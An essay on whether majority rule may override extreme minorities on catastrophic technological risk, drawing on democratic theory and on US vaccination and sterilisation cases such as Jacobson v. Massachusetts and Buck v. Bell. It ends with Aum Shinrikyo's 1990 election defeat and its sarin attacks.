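# Can a Small Extreme Minority Be Outvoted on Catastrophic Technological Risk?

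## What majority rule can settle, and why lethal risk tests it

Majority rule means choosing the option that gets more than half of the votes, with each vote counting equally. It is old and widespread. Constitutional courts settle their internal disagreements this way, and so did the five ephors of Sparta, as the legal scholar Vermeule notes in *The Force of Majority Rule*. Most questions that people settle by majority have outcomes the losers can tolerate. But a few technologies carry a catastrophic risk, a chance of death or ruin on the scale of a whole population, up to human extinction. People disagree about whether to run such risks, and sometimes one side is a small minority whose views nearly everyone else finds extreme.

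Suppose a machine would probably make 100 people healthier and richer but might kill them all. If 95 of them refuse the gamble and 5 want it, outvoting the 5 seems plainly right, but if 51 want it and 49 refuse, outvoting the 49 does not. Majority rule treats both cases the same way, because the larger group wins in each.

The margin, decisive at 95 to 5 and nearly even at 51 to 49, is at most part of the explanation. If the first case were reversed, so that 95 people wanted the gamble and 5 refused, the margin would be just as wide, but many people would still hesitate because the majority would now be exposing the minority to death. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A vote count doesn't show which side is imposing the risk. Refusing can also endanger others. If an epidemic is spreading and the machine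 might stop it, leaving the machine off is also a gamble with other people's lives.

### A decision can be legitimate and wrong

The 49 could object that the machine is a bad bet, which is a complaint about correctness. They could also object that the 51 had no right to place the bet for them, which is a complaint about legitimacy, a decision's claim to be accepted and enforced even against those who think it wrong. Legitimacy and correctness are independent, since a fair election can put a fool in office and a usurper can set the right tax.

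Marmor (2005), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, gives the example of a father who chooses a ski holiday for himself and his teenage daughter. He considers her interests and chooses well, but she can still reasonably complain that he never asked her. Marmor is arguing against the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. On Raz's account, good results ultimately justify democracy. Marmor thinks this is too narrow, and that a public authority's legitimacy depends on both the soundness of its decisions and the fairness of how it makes them.

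He requires fairness in addition to soundness. So even a scrupulously fair vote on the machine would not be enough by itself, and a reckless enough choice might lack legitimacy even if the votes were counted honestly. David Estlund, another theorist of democracy, sets a low bar for soundness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, because otherwise a coin toss would work just as well.

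### Why the larger number should prevail

The usual case for majority rule is that people who share a territory need common rules but disagree about what they should be. Peter Singer observed that anyone who insists on his own plan is in effect claiming to be dictator over the life they all share. These claims conflict, and giving each person an equal say is a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount. Jeremy Waldron defends it as a way of respecting each person's point of view on matters of common concern.

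In Thomas Christiano's version of the argument, people judge their own interests badly and other people's worse, so nobody can safely take a ruler's word that he has weighed all interests equally. But anyone can check that votes are equal. Christiano also derives a duty to obey the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because a citizen who loses a fair vote and then disobeys is claiming a greater right than her neighbours to arrange the life they share. This applies directly to the 5 if they lose the vote and switch the machine on anyway.

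The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen offered a less flattering account of majority rule in 1873, writing that "we agree to try strength by counting heads instead of breaking heads". In Vermeule's reading, Stephen's minorities give way because they know they would lose a fight, whether or not they have changed their minds. A vote is then a less destructive substitute for a civil war with a predictable winner. This account explains why losers submit, but it gives them no reason to think that the winners chose well. It also assumes that the larger side has more force.

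None of this fixes the threshold at one half. Two thirds would also give each person one vote. The argument for one half came from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options and imposed four conditions on its voting rule:

- The rule must yield a definite result, a win for one option or a tie, however people vote.
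- It must ignore who cast which vote.
- It must be neutral, favouring no option in advance, including the existing state of affairs. If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It must respond to support. Gaining a supporter never hurts an option, and if the vote was a tie, one convert breaks it.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Hansen (2009) sets out the short proof in lecture slides that share the title of May's paper, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*. Because the rule ignores who voted how, only the totals matter. Suppose the totals are level and the rule picks the machine. If every voter then switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to reject the machine. But the totals are still level, so the result must also be the same as before. This is a contradiction, so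 level totals must produce a tie. If one person then changes sides, responsiveness breaks the tie in that person's direction, and each further switch the same way keeps the result there, so the side with more votes wins.

Every other rule breaks at least one condition, and Hansen gives an example for each. Counting one person's vote twice violates equality between voters. Requiring two thirds for one of the options violates neutrality. A rule that leaves the group deadlocked unless everyone agrees violates responsiveness, because a voter can switch sides without breaking the deadlock.

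Anyone who approves of outvoting the 5 but not the 49 must therefore give up one of May's conditions, and neutrality is the obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites the presumption of innocence in criminal jury trials as a case where departing from neutrality may be justifiable. A supermajority rule, which requires a share of votes above one half, can build in a similar presumption. But which option deserves the presumption is not obvious. People who expect the machine to kill and people who expect it to cure would each put the burden of proof on the other side.

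May's result also covers only two options. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the voters rank building a technology first, pausing it second and banning it third. Another third rank pausing first, banning second and building third. The remaining third dislike half-measures, so they rank banning first, building second and pausing third. Two thirds then prefer building to pausing, two thirds prefer pausing to banning, and two thirds prefer banning to building, so whoever sets the order of the pairwise votes can determine the winner.

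### When the larger number is likely to be right

Equal respect is a reason to accept a majority's decision, and the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 offers a reason to believe that the decision is correct. The theorem applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a technology is safe. Suppose that each voter is more likely than not to be right, that voters' errors are independent, and that people vote for what they believe. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

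If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of judging the machine correctly, on average 55.55 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A correct majority needs at least 51, which puts the dividing line at 50.5, roughly one standard deviation below the average. About 84% of outcomes fall above that line, so the majority is much more likely to be right than any single voter.

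If each of the 101 voters instead has a 45% chance of being right, the average number of correct votes drops to 45.45. The majority threshold is then one standard deviation above the average, so the majority is right about 16% of the time. Voting amplifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong, and the effect grows with the number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* reports that at 55% competence a majority passes 80% reliability with 71 voters, while at 51% it needs 1,771. When individuals do worse than chance, a larger electorate drives the probability of a correct decision towards zero.

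Whether voters are more likely than not to be right is a matter of fact, and it varies from question to question. For a technology that nobody has run before, there is no record to check. It is also doubtful that voters judge independently. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other but does not give them separate evidence. If a million voters have all read the same mistaken safety study, they will be mistaken together. Partly for this reason, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann reject the idea that huge electorates are infallible in *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). They point out that people may be right more often than not across all the questions they face and still be wrong more often than not about the misleading ones. A question would be misleading in this way if a new danger resembled something familiar and safe, or if a harmless novelty looked frightening.

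Even in the good case, where the majority is right 84% of the time, it errs about one time in six, and Condorcet's theorem gives every error the same weight. But if the majority wrongly condemns a safe machine, people lose its benefits, which may be large, while if it wrongly clears a lethal one, everyone dies. The voting rule that is right most often may therefore not be the one whose errors do the least damage.

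If Condorcet's conditions held in a large electorate, anyone in the minority would have excellent grounds for changing her mind. Few people accept this in practice. According to the encyclopedia's entry on democracy, scientists who disagree with most of their field may pause over the disagreement, but they do not conclude that they are mistaken.

### Rights, permanent losers and unequal stakes

Almost nobody defends majority rule without limits. Christiano's own argument includes a limit, because an assembly that votes to strip some citizens of their rights destroys the equality that gave it authority. Other theorists think certain rights, including bodily integrity, limit what a majority may do even if democracy doesn't depend on them. The best-known limit of this kind is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that society may restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. In the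 case of the machine, the people who want to run it can claim a freedom to experiment, and the people who refuse can claim a right not to be killed by others. But a right against every risk, however small, would forbid driving a car, so the people who refuse have to explain how much risk is too much.

A different limit on majority rule protects groups that lose every vote. Indigenous peoples inside larger states are the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes their position from tyranny, because the majority may sincerely be trying to treat them well but never agree with them about what that involves. Christiano holds that permanent defeat weakens a democracy's authority over the losing group.

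People who lose a vote can usually hope to win a later one. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed formally that, over the long run, majority rule gives people their way most often if they do not know which side they will be on and have no special attachment to the status quo. But someone who loses a vote on a potentially lethal technology may not live to take part in later ones.

Rae's reasoning also assumes that every vote matters equally to everyone. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead propose that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it, meaning how much the decision affects her interests, not how strongly she feels about it. Suppose 60 people would mildly enjoy a new road and 40 would lose their gardens to it. With one vote each, the road is approved. If each of the 40 has a weight of 2 and each of the 60 a weight of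 1, the road loses by 80 to 60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if each person's weight equals the difference the choice makes to her interests, and everyone votes for her own interests, the weighted vote always selects the option with the greater total of interests. That total can be calculated in a way that gives priority to the worst off.

In the case of the machine, everyone stands to lose a life, so the stakes are roughly equal. The proposal therefore gives everyone an equal vote, which is ordinary majority rule, and 51 still beats 49. One could refine the weights, since the young have more years to lose and a dying patient has more to gain from a cure, but the refinements would not necessarily favour those who refuse. The theorem gives little help either, because the interests of people who will live or die together barely conflict. They disagree mostly about how likely the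 machine is to kill and whether the prize is worth it, and some of them must be wrong about the odds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing objectionable in letting people vote on conflicting beliefs if the beliefs are reasonably informed. But their guarantee of the best outcome assumes that people vote for their real interests, so it fails if people misjudge those interests.

The proposal does change who votes. An electorate is the people entitled to vote on a question, who may be fewer than the people it affects. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want everyone with a stake to have some power, and they think the worldwide consequences of many present decisions call for some kind of world government. If the machine could kill people outside the room, the 100 voters are the wrong electorate. Trustees would represent the interests of children and future generations. On the main political questions, however,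 Brighouse and Fleurbaey would make the whole electorate the trustee. Present voters would then be responsible for considering the interests of the unborn, and no votes would be added on their behalf.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also have an unusual view of rights. For them, a right mostly marks out a decision in which only one person has a stake, such as what she thinks or where she lives. With a catastrophic risk, everyone has a stake in what anyone does. On this view, neither someone who wants to run the experiment nor someone who objects can claim that the decision is a private matter, so each is left with a vote. Some philosophers share the concern for affected people but dispute the weighting. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and defend a rival that they think fits better with personal autonomy.

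### A vote, a veto and permission to act

People appeal to equality to demand very different things. Equal standing, in the sense that the arguments from respect support, means having the same vote and the same right to be heard as anyone else, so a person can have equal standing and still be outvoted.

A veto is the power of one person or group to stop an option whatever the others want. Some arguments from liberty seem to lead there, because a person who must live under a decision she opposed is not, in any simple sense, governing herself. Permission to act is the reverse, a freedom to go ahead whatever the others want. Each can be handed out with perfect equality, one to a person. The results for the 100 people and the machine are nothing alike:

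| What each person has | Supporters needed to run the machine | If 5 want it | If 51 want it | If 95 want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to act | 1 | It runs | It runs | It runs |
| One vote, under majority rule | 51 | It stays off | It runs | It runs |
| A veto on running it | 100 | It stays off | It stays off | It stays off |

Majority rule, universal permission and a universal veto all treat voters alike, as May required, but only majority rule is also neutral between the options. Universal permission favours running the machine, and a universal veto favours leaving it off. Extending the veto to both options wouldn't help, because a divided group could then neither run the machine nor decide to leave it off.

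The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out when a sensible person choosing a voting rule in advance would want something close to a veto. She considers both the harm that others may do her by deciding without her consent and the burden of haggling. The harm vanishes under unanimity, but the haggling becomes enormous as the rule approaches it. For everyday business, the combined burden is lowest somewhere near majority rule. If the harm in question is her death and everyone else's, she would want a rule much closer to unanimity, at least where doing nothing is safe. Where doing nothing also kills people, some die while the haggling continues.

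### Those who would run the risk, those who refuse it, those who warn of it

A small group with extreme views can disagree with the majority about a danger in three ways. Its members may want to run a risk that nearly everyone else rejects, like the 5 who want to switch the machine on. They may refuse to bear a risk that nearly everyone else accepts. Or they may warn of a danger that nearly everyone else thinks is absurd. "Extreme" here means only that a view is far from what most people believe, which is not evidence that the view is false.

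The three groups want different things. People who would run the risk want permission, or enough votes to go ahead, while people who refuse to bear it want a veto. People who warn want a hearing first, which equal standing already gives them. But a hearing is unlikely to satisfy someone who expects to die soon, so they often go on to demand that everything stop until someone has checked. They also disagree with the majority about how large the risk is. Refusers and their opponents can agree that the machine has a 1% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether that is acceptable. People who warn put the chance at 1% and the majority puts it at zero, so the majority does not think it is imposing any risk. Condorcet's question of who is likely to be right therefore matters more in this dispute than in the refusers'.

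Whether a group is refusing a risk or imposing one can depend on the starting point. Someone who refuses a vaccine avoids a risk to her own body but, if the disease is infectious, imposes another on the people around her.

### What sets catastrophic technology apart

Votes on roads, taxes and school curricula also leave minorities outvoted, and democracies cope with that. Three features of catastrophic technological risk strain the arguments for majority rule in a way that ordinary politics does not.

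One reason lethal risk tests majority rule is that the outcome cannot be undone. Losing voters tolerate decisions largely because they may be able to repeal them later. Voters can remove a bad government and learn from the experience, but after an extinction nobody is left to do either. Refusing a technology may also be permanent for people who would have been saved by a treatment it made possible, although the rest of the population can still reconsider.

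The danger also reaches people who have no vote, such as foreigners, children, and people not yet born. Giving the 100 people in the room an equal say respects those 100, but not the people next door whom the machine would also kill. A unanimous vote would respect those neighbors no more than a vote of 51 to 49.

Finally, one actor may be enough to cause the catastrophe. Stephen's bargain holds because the larger side would win a fight, so the losers gain nothing by defying the vote. But if five people in a hundred can build the machine in a basement, being outnumbered doesn't make them the weaker side. The other 95 can win every vote and still die from what the five do afterwards, unless someone finds out in time and has the power to stop them.

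## Free belief and restricted action: the smallpox vaccination case of 1905

During a smallpox outbreak, one person's choice could endanger a whole town, however the town had voted. In early 1902 the disease was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. State law allowed a local board of health to order vaccination for everyone if it thought public safety required it. On 27 February the Cambridge board ordered vaccination for all residents who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. The vaccine was free, and an adult who refused it owed a fine of five dollars, around $200 in today's money. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused, and a jury found him guilty.

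Jacobson took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court, whose opinion in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) lists what he had wanted to tell the jury. He said that a childhood vaccination had made him ill for a long time and that his son had also reacted badly. He also said that vaccines quite often did permanent damage and occasionally killed, and that no test could predict whom they would hurt. The trial judge excluded all of this as immaterial. An encyclopedia entry by Morgan (1986), *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, describes the objection as religious, but the reasons listed in the opinion are medical.

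Jacobson's lawyers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. They argued that 34 states had no compulsory vaccination and no more smallpox than the rest. They also complained that the law excused children whom a doctor certified as unfit but made no such exception for adults. Massachusetts answered that the legislature had to choose between the anti-vaccinationists and most of the medical profession, and that courts should not hear experts on the question.

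The Court ruled against Jacobson by seven votes to two, with Justices David Brewer and Rufus Peckham dissenting without giving reasons. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, held that the principle of self-defence allows a community to protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. He argued that liberty had never meant freedom from all restraint. Officials could quarantine a healthy traveller if there had been yellow fever on his ship, and the army could conscript a man and send him into gunfire. Harlan also reasoned that if a minority could defy the order, so could any one person, and the safety of an entire population would depend on "the notions of a single individual".

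This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, which would have let Jacobson stop the vaccination of Cambridge. But he asked only for an exemption, which would have left his neighbours free to protect themselves. To rule out exemptions too, Harlan's argument needs a further premise, either that exemptions add up until they defeat the measure or that a single exempt person can do great harm alone. Exemptions from a smallpox order do add up, because the disease needs unprotected people to spread.

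Harlan said the choice of method belonged to the legislature, and did not claim to know that vaccination was the best one. He quoted with approval a recent ruling in which New York judges went further, granting that science might one day prove the common belief in vaccination wrong but holding that lawmakers could act on it anyway. On this view, the law's legitimacy did not depend on the belief being correct. The evidence for vaccination was nonetheless strong. Harlan's footnotes include figures from an epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870–71, when 1.77% of vaccinated residents caught smallpox, against 46.3% of those with no protection. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as wealth, but hardly by enough to explain a 26-fold gap.

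Harlan also said that courts should strike down a health law that has "no real or substantial relation" to public health, or that plainly invades constitutional rights. They may step in when officials go far beyond what safety reasonably requires, or treat particular people arbitrarily. Vaccinating an adult whose state of health made it dangerous would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", and a court could protect him. Jacobson feared that vaccination would be dangerous for him. Harlan replied that a childhood illness did not show that Jacobson was unfit in 1902, and that he had never offered to prove that he was unfit. Jacobson's lawyers had already explained that he made no offer because the statute recognised no such defence for adults, so the judge would have had to exclude the evidence.

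The Court upheld a fine, with jail for anyone who did not pay it. According to Jacobson's lawyers, no state vaccinated people by force.

### Mill's corn dealer

Jacobson remained free to believe that vaccination was useless and to say so from the pulpit. Massachusetts's highest court had ruled only that his opinion could not excuse him from the vaccination order. Under this rule, known as the belief–action distinction, opinions are free but the law may restrict conduct. A majority can therefore overrule a minority about what people do without ruling on anyone's beliefs.

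The best-known philosophical defence of restricting actions more than beliefs is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under Mill's harm principle, a person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason to coerce him, so Cambridge could justify fining Jacobson only to protect the people he might infect. Mill gave opinions much stronger protection. If everyone in the world but one agreed, he wrote, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them. Mill argued that the dissenter may be right, and that even if he is wrong, people who never hear a belief challenged tend to forget the reasons for it.

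Mill did not protect every utterance. He thought a writer should be free to claim in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but might deserve punishment for saying the same thing to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house, or for handing it round the mob on a placard. Corn dealers were objects of popular hatred, as the journalist Nick Cohen notes, so the danger was plausible. Newspaper readers have time to hear a reply, but the mob may act before anyone can give one.

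### From polygamy to peyote

American judges drew a similar line in cases about religion. George Reynolds, a Mormon in the Territory of Utah, practised polygamy when it was a central tenet of his church. A federal court sentenced him to two years of hard labour and a $500 fine, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reynolds v. United States (1879)*. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Laws "are made for the government of actions", the justices wrote in *Reynolds v. United States*, and may restrict religious practices but not beliefs. If belief excused a practice, the same marriage would be a crime for an unbeliever and lawful for a believer, and someone whose faith required human sacrifice could claim a right to perform it. The Massachusetts court cited this case against Jacobson.

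In *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940) the distinction helped a minority. Newton Cantwell and his two sons, all Jehovah's Witnesses, were preaching in a mostly Catholic part of New Haven, where one son played two Catholic passers-by a record attacking their church. Connecticut convicted all three of soliciting without a permit, and that son of breach of the peace. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. It held that the constitutional right to practise a religion binds the states as well as Congress, and that freedom to believe is absolute while freedom to act is not. But it also limited how far a state may restrict religious action. Connecticut had exceeded those limits by letting an official decide which causes counted as religious, and by punishing the son for offending listeners he had not threatened.

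Four years later, in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Court ruled against another Jehovah's Witness, Sarah Prince, upholding her conviction under a child-labour law for taking her nine-year-old niece out in the evening to offer religious magazines on the street. The justices also remarked that religious freedom does not include the liberty to expose a community or a child to communicable disease. The case did not involve a vaccine refusal, so the remark had no bearing on the outcome. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR as Doctrinal Signal* (Rothschild, 2026) shows that the Court nevertheless kept returning to it as the standard example of a limit on religious liberty.

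In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that "revengeance" against the government might become necessary. Ohio had convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may punish someone for urging others to break the law only if he intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This rule turns Mill's contrast between the newspaper and the mob into a test that courts can apply.

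From the 1960s the Court had sometimes required governments to show a compelling reason before burdening a religious practice. Amish parents won an exemption from compulsory high school under this test in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) largely ended that requirement. Two drug counsellors in Oregon had lost their jobs for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony, and the state then refused them unemployment benefits. The Court sided with Oregon, ruling that a neutral law that applies to everyone may forbid an act even if someone's religion demands it. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the alternative would require religious exemptions from almost every civic duty, and gave compulsory vaccination as one example.

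### Religious exemptions in 2025 and 2026

Scalia's example became uncertain in 2025. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* the Court held that parents with religious objections could withdraw young children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender themes. Under the ruling, a law that substantially interferes with a child's religious development must pass the strictest legal test, even if it is neutral and applies to everyone. That December the justices set aside a judgment upholding New York's school vaccination law and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. Rothschild points out that they had never before set aside a judgment in favour of a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. They gave no further explanation.

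The plaintiffs were Amish parents and schools. New York had fined three of the schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The state had allowed religious exemptions from 1966 until 2019, when legislators repealed them after the country's worst measles outbreak in over 25 years. The repeal passed by 84 votes to 61 in one chamber and 36 to 26 in the other, and it kept the exemption for children whom a vaccine would injure. The objectors' lawyers wrote that New York might exempt someone whose lungs a vaccine would harm, but "if it would harm your soul, you may not", according to KBEW 98 Country's *Parents can opt their children out of LGBTQ friendly storybooks*.

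On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the law a second time in *Miller v. McDonald*. The judges reasoned that a medical exemption serves the law's purpose because it protects the health of a child who cannot safely have a particular vaccine, and it ends when the medical reason does. The religious exemption, by contrast, had covered every vaccine for a child's whole time at school. The judges also found that *Mahmoud*, the storybook case, did not help the Amish, because it was about what schools teach, and a vaccination rule does not teach children anything. The Amish argued that vaccination was the heavier burden, since parents can counter a lesson at home but cannot reverse a vaccination. The judges replied that a heavier burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden. That may settle what *Mahmoud* requires, but it does not answer the moral complaint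 that the state is demanding something the family can never undo.

A different appeals court had reached the same result for West Virginia in April. A dissenting judge read the Supreme Court's December order as an instruction to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccines. The Supreme Court has since rejected emergency requests from a Catholic mother in New York (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y*) and, on 3 December, from a father in Maine. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted both. Maine voters had backed removing religious exemptions in a referendum, with 71% in favor, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026).

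Denying an emergency request leaves the underlying question undecided, and by October the Amish challenge was back before the Supreme Court, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026). For now, states may require vaccination for school without exempting religious objectors.

### Where belief and action are hard to separate

Recruiting and teaching are speech, but they can also be early steps in a crime. Legislators who fear a group are tempted to act against its members before any of them has done anything. Idaho once denied the vote to anyone who belonged to an organisation that taught polygamy, including Mormons who had only one wife. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Davis v. Beason* (1890). In 1996 the Court said that states could no longer deny people the vote for advocating a practice.

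*Brandenburg* protects recruiters unless a crime is imminent. That rule suits a mob, which will attack within minutes or disperse, much better than it suits a patient group. Members of a sect that plans mass killing, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan, may talk for years without any one speech coming just before the act. Conspiracy law closes part of the gap, because agreeing to commit a crime is itself an offence, though in many cases there must also be some step towards carrying it out.

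Mill's remedy for a bad opinion is a better argument, but arguing against technical instructions doesn't stop them from working. There is therefore a case for restricting such details even where no crime is imminent. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government gave up the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. Restrictions may also hinder people who warn of a danger, since they often need details to be believed. The bomb article's writer said he was trying to show that official secrecy prevented public debate about the weapons. Lawmakers can instead leave speech alone and forbid people to make or possess the dangerous thing.

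Jacobson's case is also hard to fit into the distinction between belief and action because his offence was a failure to act. Mill accepted that people can harm others by inaction, and he thought society could make a person testify in court or share in the common defence. But he wanted much more caution about compelling acts than about forbidding them. A ban usually leaves a person many other things to do, while an order to be vaccinated leaves only one way to comply. Lawmakers can soften such an order by offering an alternative, as New York does by letting parents who refuse vaccines teach their children at home. The Amish plaintiffs, however, say that learning in a group is a vital part of a child's spiritual development.

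Vaccination laws are easier to accept when the majority can go ahead and excuse the objectors, as when a state exempts an Amish child from a vaccine. That compromise is unavailable for a machine that might kill everyone. Nobody can exempt the objectors from the risk, so the decision to run the machine or leave it off applies to everyone.

The distinction also gives little guidance on conduct that carries only a small chance of harm. Jacobson was apparently in perfect health and quite possibly would never have infected anyone. Mill allowed society to intervene where there was a definite risk of damage, but did not say how large that risk had to be. In *Miller*, the Amish argued that because their communities are tiny and remote, they endanger New Yorkers far less than all the medically exempt children in the state combined. The judges refused to measure the risk one person or one small group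 at a time, and considered what would follow from the exemption as a whole.

The risk of an outbreak depends on the total number of exemptions. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempt child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an outbreak in a given year. One exemption adds very little risk, but with 10,000 exempt children and independent risks, the chance of at least one outbreak is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Where the children live also matters. Shortly before the repeal, only 1.53% of pupils in New York's private and parochial schools had religious exemptions, but in six schools in Rockland County, the centre of the measles outbreak, the share was as high as 20%. City health officials traced 44 cases to a single exempt child. In the Amish schools, nearly every pupil was unvaccinated.

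So a majority can often safely excuse a few objectors if they are scattered, but less so if they live together. With a catastrophic technology, even one objector may be too many, because a single act could cause the disaster. If an experiment has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, so that experiment is a serious risk on its own. But this conclusion depends on the one in a million estimate, and almost any activity can be made to look intolerable by assigning it a tiny probability of enormous disaster. A majority that restricts people on such grounds should have good evidence for its estimate. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization without good evidence that it was needed.

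### Carrie Buck's sterilisation

The most serious objection to *Jacobson* is that the Supreme Court relied on it in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) to approve forced sterilisation. Carrie Buck was 18 when a Virginia institution for people it classed as "feebleminded" chose her for the operation. Her foster family had sent her there after she became pregnant, which she said was the result of rape by one of their relatives. Virginia argued that she, her mother and her baby shared a hereditary mental defect. The Court ruled for Virginia by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had voted with the majority in *Jacobson*, wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Like Harlan, he used the example of soldiers, arguing that if the state could ask its best citizens for their lives, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people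 he considered a burden on it. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century.

The state acted against Buck because of what it believed she was, not because she had refused an order or endangered anyone, so a strict distinction between belief and action would have protected her. Holmes avoided that distinction by treating the children she might have as the harm. If harm includes the burden that people who do not yet exist might place on the public, a majority can find harm in almost any case.

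A demand for evidence of danger should have stopped the operation. People in Cambridge were already catching smallpox, whereas the danger in Virginia was a prediction, and part of the evidence for it was a social worker's impression that Buck's seven-month-old daughter did not look quite normal. The girl later made her school's honour roll. But Harlan had let legislators act on a common belief backed by good medical authority, and in 1927 many educated people and prominent doctors believed in eugenics. The limit works only if judges examine the evidence for themselves, which Massachusetts had urged them not to do in 1905.

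Holmes's opinion failed more clearly on proportion. Jacobson faced a small fine, while Buck faced surgical sterilization. Harlan had said that courts could intervene when officials went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. Holmes did not ask what emergency called for an operation on a healthy young woman, though taking Harlan's limit seriously would have required it.

Virginia's law also applied only to people in its institutions. The Cambridge order covered every adult who lacked a recent vaccination, including the neighbours and relatives of those who made it, and people have a reason to keep a burden light when they must bear it themselves. Massachusetts had conceded in 1905 that a health board could not arbitrarily single out one class of people. Its lawyers cited *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), in which a federal court ended a plague quarantine that San Francisco had enforced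 against Chinese residents. Holmes dismissed the same argument in *Buck* as "the usual last resort" of constitutional lawyers. It succeeded fifteen years later in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), when the Court struck down a law that sterilised repeat thieves but spared embezzlers, though the Court has never formally overruled *Buck*. Equal treatment is not enough by itself, however, since a law that sterilised everyone would satisfy it.

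Three courts heard Buck's case, but they did not save her either. The historian Paul Lombardo later established that her lawyer was a former director of the institution and a friend of the man who had drafted the law. The lawyer called no witnesses for her. A hearing protects a minority only if someone seriously contests the majority's facts before a judge who is willing to listen. Jacobson asked for that kind of hearing in 1902, and the trial judge refused. It probably would not have changed the result for him, because vaccination worked, but it might have changed the result for Buck.

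## An extreme group that lost an election: Aum Shinrikyo in Japan

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that combined yoga and Buddhist practice with prophecies of Armageddon. Its founder, Shoko Asahara (legal name Chizuo Matsumoto), demanded absolute devotion to himself as guru. In August 1989 Tokyo's government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it tax exemption. The group formed a political party the same year, and in February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for the lower house of Japan's parliament.

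Aum's candidates campaigned on a warning that catastrophe would come unless Japan embraced the group's teachings, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*. Campaigners in elephant masks chanted Asahara's name to music. All 25 candidates lost. Asahara received 1,783 votes in a Tokyo district where roughly half a million people voted, or fewer than four votes in every thousand. Aum's members had equal standing under majority rule, since they could vote, stand and campaign on the same terms as anyone else, but almost nobody agreed with them.

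On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute against the group. Seven people died, an eighth died of her injuries in 2008, and about 600 others fell ill. On 20 March 1995, ten members, five of them as drivers, attacked three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush. The Independent reports at least 14 dead and more than 5,000 sickened, though some counts put the injured above 6,000. Older accounts give fewer deaths because the fourteenth victim died in 2020. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

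### Whether the defeat led to the attacks

Aum had killed before it lost the election. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum followers, along with his wife and infant son. An article in Fair Observer dates the group's turn to violence earlier. In late 1988, a follower died by accident during cold-water austerities, and the leaders hid the death because they feared the news would discredit Asahara and help his critics. A few months later, members killed a man who knew about the death and wanted to leave.

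Other accounts give the election more weight. Aum's violence intensified after the defeat, according to The Irish Times' *A History of Aum* (2002), and the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack* describes the group becoming more paranoid and talking more about Armageddon from then on. Asahara blamed a conspiracy for the result. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, date the group's first attempts at mass poisoning, which failed, to the spring of 1990, within months of the vote. Ian Reader, a historian of Japanese religion, explains the violence mainly by Aum's internal life, including its harsh discipline and its need to silence defectors, and treats the election as one humiliation among several.

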